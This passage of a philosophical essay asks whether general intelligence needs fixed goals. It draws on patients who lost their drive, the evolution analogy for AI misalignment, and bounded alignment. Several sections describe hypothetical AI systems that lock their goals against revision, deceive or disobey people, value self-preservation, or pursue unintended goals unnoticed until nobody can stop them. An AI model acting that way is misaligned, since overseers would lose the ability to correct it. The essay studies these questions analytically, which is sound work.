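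A retired police officer with similar damage never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his old favourites. One morning, the parents of a 19-year-old woman left her on a bench in her Corsican village to rest for a little while, and she was still sitting there after sunset.

Their intelligence had survived to a surprising extent. The professor's memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high. In 1989, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain* mentions a businessman with the condition who could still play high-level bridge. It also quotes the neurologists Laplane and Dubois, who wrote that such a patient's mind is "on stand-by" when the patient is alone.

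The most detailed scores are in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (2019), in which Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker. He came out of a coma after a heroin overdose with no initiative and, he told them, a completely empty mind.

| Test | Typical score | After 15 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about abstract patterns (Raven's matrices) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
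| Verbal intelligence | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Words produced that begin with a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Categories completed in a card-sorting test | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |

Between these two assessments, LD's loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began to choose films and go shopping, and he had dreams again. His score for abstract reasoning, which was already average when he had hardly any drive, did not rise. A travelling salesman in Habib's paper had poor memory and abstract reasoning after two small strokes. Both returned to normal within a year, but his inertia remained. Drive and thinking recovered largely independently in these two patients, so the condition is probably not just a general loss of mental power.

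The scores are also a reason not to call these minds intact. LD did badly at producing words and sorting cards, and the professor failed the card test too. In that test, the patient has to guess the sorting rule and is told only whether each card is right. The professor hadn't found the first rule after 50 cards. Both tasks require people to come up with possibilities, whereas Raven's matrices offer answers to choose from. Perhaps thinking of possibilities needs some of the drive that these patients had lost. Or the same injuries may have damaged two separate abilities, as Riveros and colleagues think happened to LD.

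*Disconnecting force from money* compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit to thirteen with Parkinson's disease. Both groups did equally well when told how hard to squeeze a handle. They could also win money by squeezing harder. Larger sums affected how much they sweated, a sign of emotional response, similarly in both groups. But the patients with auto-activation deficit squeezed no harder for a large sum than for a small one.

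*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (2013) describes the other experiment. Adam, Leff and colleagues tested KD, a man of 41 who had lost his job after two strokes and couldn't be bothered to claim unemployment benefit. His IQ was in the normal range. A light turned from red to amber to green, and the sooner KD looked at a target after green, the more money he got, with a fine of 10 pence for looking too early. Because an eye movement takes about a fifth of a second to prepare, he could win large sums only by guessing when green would come. Healthy volunteers moved early enough to be guessing in 42% of trials, but KD did so in only 8%. He followed the instructions and earned 14 pence a trial, compared with their 18. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, he guessed much more often. Longer treatment with a related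 drug made him more motivated and sociable.

The patients in the handle task resemble the system Shah imagined, which knows how to bring about outcomes and ignores this knowledge when it acts. They seemed to register that more money was better, but this didn't affect what they did. So winning more money was not a goal for them in the strong sense, at least in this task.

The patients had not lost all their goals, though. Someone playing bridge well is trying to win, and someone working through Raven's matrices is trying to find the missing pattern. Another person supplied these goals and the patients adopted them, much as a goal-conditioned system does. Some patients also did pointless things unprompted. One of Laplane's patients felt compelled to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and a patient in Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* could not stop counting ceiling tiles. The cases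 are good evidence that a person can reason well with very few goals of their own, but they provide no evidence that anyone can reason without even an assigned goal.

These cases also leave open how a mind becomes intelligent. All these patients grew up with normal drives, and the professor had spent decades getting up early to work. Children learn by grabbing things, asking questions and caring about the answers, and an infant with no drive might never learn to talk. A machine might not have the same difficulty. A language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting text that people wrote and developers collected, and it needs no curiosity to do this.

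### Many goals, and changing ones

Most people do have goals of their own, but these look very different from a paperclip maximiser's. In his 2022 essay, nostalgebraist describes the usual picture of an AGI as a set of abilities inside a wrapper. The wrapper contains one fixed final goal and controls which abilities the AGI uses and when. He doesn't think people have a wrapper. They have abilities that involve pursuing something, such as playing chess or planning a journey, but no separate, permanent goal that these abilities all serve. Somebody might take up chess for the company, come to love the game for itself, and give it up when a child is born.

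People can also think about whether their goals are worth having. Häggström's paperclip maximiser can do this too, but it judges every alternative by the number of paperclips, so it nearly always keeps the goal it has. A person who wonders whether to go on putting work before friends has no fixed standard. She may judge her ambition by its effect on her friendships, then next year judge a friendship by its effect on her work, and she might change the ambition or the friendship as a result.

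A sceptic could reply that people have a fixed underlying goal, such as pleasure, and that only their means to it change. But a woman who leaves her house to a hospital in her will won't be alive to enjoy the result. The sceptic could answer that she enjoys the thought of it now. However, if every possible choice counts as seeking pleasure, the theory predicts nothing, and pleasure is a goal only in the weak sense.

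A better reply concedes that humans have no wrapper but denies that this tells us much about more capable minds. People put up with conflicts among their goals partly because they can't do much about them. Nobody can edit their own brain to settle permanently how many hours of work an evening with friends is worth. A machine that could edit itself might do this, because conflicts among its goals waste resources and leave it open to money pumps. It would then have a reason to protect the result from further change. On this view, lacking a wrapper is a stage that minds pass through as they become more capable.

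This is possible, but a mind can settle its conflicts for the time being without making the settlement permanent. Many people who have thought hard about their values would refuse an offer to have those values fixed permanently, because they expect to learn something. If a machine had that attitude, more intelligence would help it to keep its goals open to revision. Whether it had the attitude would depend on how people made it, so we can't infer it from human beings. Human beings do show that a species can get as far as physics and spaceflight without a fixed final goal.

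### Whether intelligence needs drives

In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the human case, that no agent could succeed in a dangerous and changing world without drives like hunger and curiosity. He argues that we should understand general intelligence by studying animals, especially humans, because they are the only examples we have. He defines it as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf" in almost any situation it meets there. In his view, this ability is rooted in those drives, and self-preservation is among the most basic of them.

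He then lists thirteen traits that a useful AGI would need, including autonomy, self-motivation, imagination and lifelong learning. Even a robot waiter would need them all, because without them it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. The same traits would let it deceive and disobey people, and years of learning could undo any good behaviour it started with. So Minai thinks nobody will ever build an AGI that is both powerful and perfectly aligned.

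Part of this is true by definition. If general intelligence must serve the agent's own interests, then an oracle with no interests doesn't have it, however many questions it can answer. The argument about the waiter is more substantial, since a waiter who sees a spilled drink should fetch a cloth without being told. But fetching the cloth is a subgoal of looking after the customers, and Minai accepts that a person may specify the ultimate goal. Self-preservation could also be just a means to that goal, since a robot waiter has to avoid falling down the stairs to serve customers on time.

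Auto-activation deficit supports Minai in one respect. Despite his normal IQ, KD would have been a very poor waiter, because nobody could have prompted him often enough. Prompting a machine is much easier, since a few lines of code could make it check every ten seconds whether anything in the restaurant needed attention. Even frequent prompting might not be enough for patients, because Habib notes that it sometimes fails. But many recovered most of their abilities when somebody spoke to them, which suggests that outside prompts could do some of what drives do for people.

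### The evolution analogy

If people have goals, we can ask what gave them those goals and whether they pursue the ones they were "supposed" to have. Natural selection is the nearest thing people have to a maker. It favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations, so over millions of years it selected our ancestors for reproductive success, including that of their relatives. Yet people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and join monasteries. In many countries they have fewer than two children on average, although they could afford to raise more children than their great-grandparents did.

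Yudkowsky, Soares and others treat this as a warning about AI. In their account, evolution optimised for one simple criterion, having descendants, and produced a general intelligence that doesn't care about it. For a long time, the things people wanted went along with having descendants, so their behaviour wouldn't have shown that they
didn't care about the criterion itself. Reliable contraception then let people pursue those things without having children. A biologist may understand exactly what natural selection favoured and still decide not to have children, just as the factory maximiser may understand what its owner wanted and go on making paperclips. Yudkowsky, Soares and others fear that training could produce an accidental maximiser in the same way, and that nobody would notice until it had new options.

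Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 to comparing evolution with the training of an AI. Evolution shaped the genome, which builds a brain that can learn and roughly determines what that brain will find rewarding. The learning itself happens within a lifetime. Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the code that developers write, and a lifetime to a training run. He expects people to write the code for AGI themselves rather than find it through a blind search that resembles evolution. If he is right, we should look at how a child acquires values to find out what training does to a machine's goals.

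Quintin Pope added in 2023 that the story about contraception doesn't show a mind changing its behaviour in a new situation. People who use condoms today grew up in the modern world, and their brains learned from its rewards. Someone who loves ice cream, for example, has usually eaten some and enjoyed it. Comparing Ice Age people with modern people is therefore like comparing two models trained on different data, whereas the warning is about one model that goes wrong after release.

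Pope and Alex Turner had also argued in 2022 that learning within a lifetime is a rich source of evidence that people had neglected. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. It can't contain a description of your grandmother, but most people who grow up with a kind grandmother come to care about her. They care about *her*, not just the pleasant feelings she causes, which is why few would accept a drug that gave them those feelings but made them forget her. So crude rewards, such as warmth, food and smiling faces, can lead a learner to value particular things in the world. Turner and Pope thought that anyone who wants to give an AI good values should study how this happens.

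I find these objections mostly right as far as they concern the mechanism.

Developers adjust a network's weights in response to what it does, which evolution never did to a brain. They can also choose the training data, examine the network as it learns and start again if they dislike the result. Learning within a lifetime is the better analogy, but it is only partly reassuring, because it also produces goals that nobody intended. A girl whose parents give her sweets for practising the piano may become a musician, learn to play just well enough to get the sweets, or end up hating the piano. Byrnes himself expects it to be hard to give a machine that learns like a brain the motives its makers want.

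Evolution still shows that a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that it will happen to a network trained with some care. Some critics doubt that it happened even to humans, since there are about eight billion of us and most people still want children. That is a fair point about the past, but the warning is about what happens as people gain more control over their lives, and falling birth rates are evidence against the critics there.

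### Goals that no designer chose

Premise 2 oddly implies that people are neither aligned nor misaligned with evolution, because it depends on what a system's makers intended, and natural selection has no intentions. This is true even of a man who has no children. Parents do have intentions, but they don't design their children's minds, and many would be glad to see a child find a goal they hadn't thought of.

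So humans, the one established case of natural general intelligence, have goals that no designer chose. They are a real example of the gap in the paperclip argument, because premise 1 can be true of every human without any of them being aligned in the sense of premise 2.

People do fit in with one another to some extent, and Minai takes this as the realistic standard for machines. His *bounded alignment* requires an agent's behaviour to be acceptable almost always, to almost everyone it affects, as we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. This doesn't require shared final goals, so two neighbours can meet the standard while wanting quite different things from life.

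The standard we apply to people may be too low for a very capable machine. If 99.9% of a person's decisions are acceptable, the rest will mostly be minor lapses, such as rudeness. At the same rate, a system that makes a million important decisions a day would make a thousand unacceptable ones. People also behave well partly because others can stop them, and the paperclip maximisers in the stories are dangerous because nobody can stop them.

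### How much one species can show

If human beings have no fixed final goal, then general intelligence doesn't require one, whatever machines turn out to be like. Nearly all people do have some goals, which supports the claim that every general intelligence has *some* goals but doesn't prove it, because humans are only one example of general intelligence.

An old rule in probability theory gives some idea of how much. If all of the $n$ cases you have seen have some property, and you knew nothing beforehand about how common it was, the chance that the next case has it too is

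$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If the human species counts as one case of general intelligence with goals, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of two thirds that the next general intelligence will have goals too. If each of the eight billion people alive counts as a case, the probability is almost exactly 1. Counting species is better, because people inherited their brains from the same ancestors and so don't provide independent evidence. Even two thirds is generous, since the rule assumes that the next case comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, which isn't true of a machine.

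Counting more animals adds only limited support for the claim that general intelligence requires goals, because all animals evolved and may share features that intelligence doesn't need. Minai includes every animal with a brain, and octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from ours. But powered flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and all of them flapped their wings, so someone in 1700 might reasonably have concluded that flight requires flapping. Aeroplanes fly without flapping because engineers can use propellers and jet engines, which evolution never produced.

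Evolution can explain why intelligent animals have drives even if intelligence doesn't require them. An animal that doesn't look for food or avoid danger leaves few descendants, however well it thinks. Even worms look for food, and drives existed long before general intelligence. General intelligence therefore evolved in creatures that already had drives, so we would expect to find the two together in people whether or not one depends on the other.
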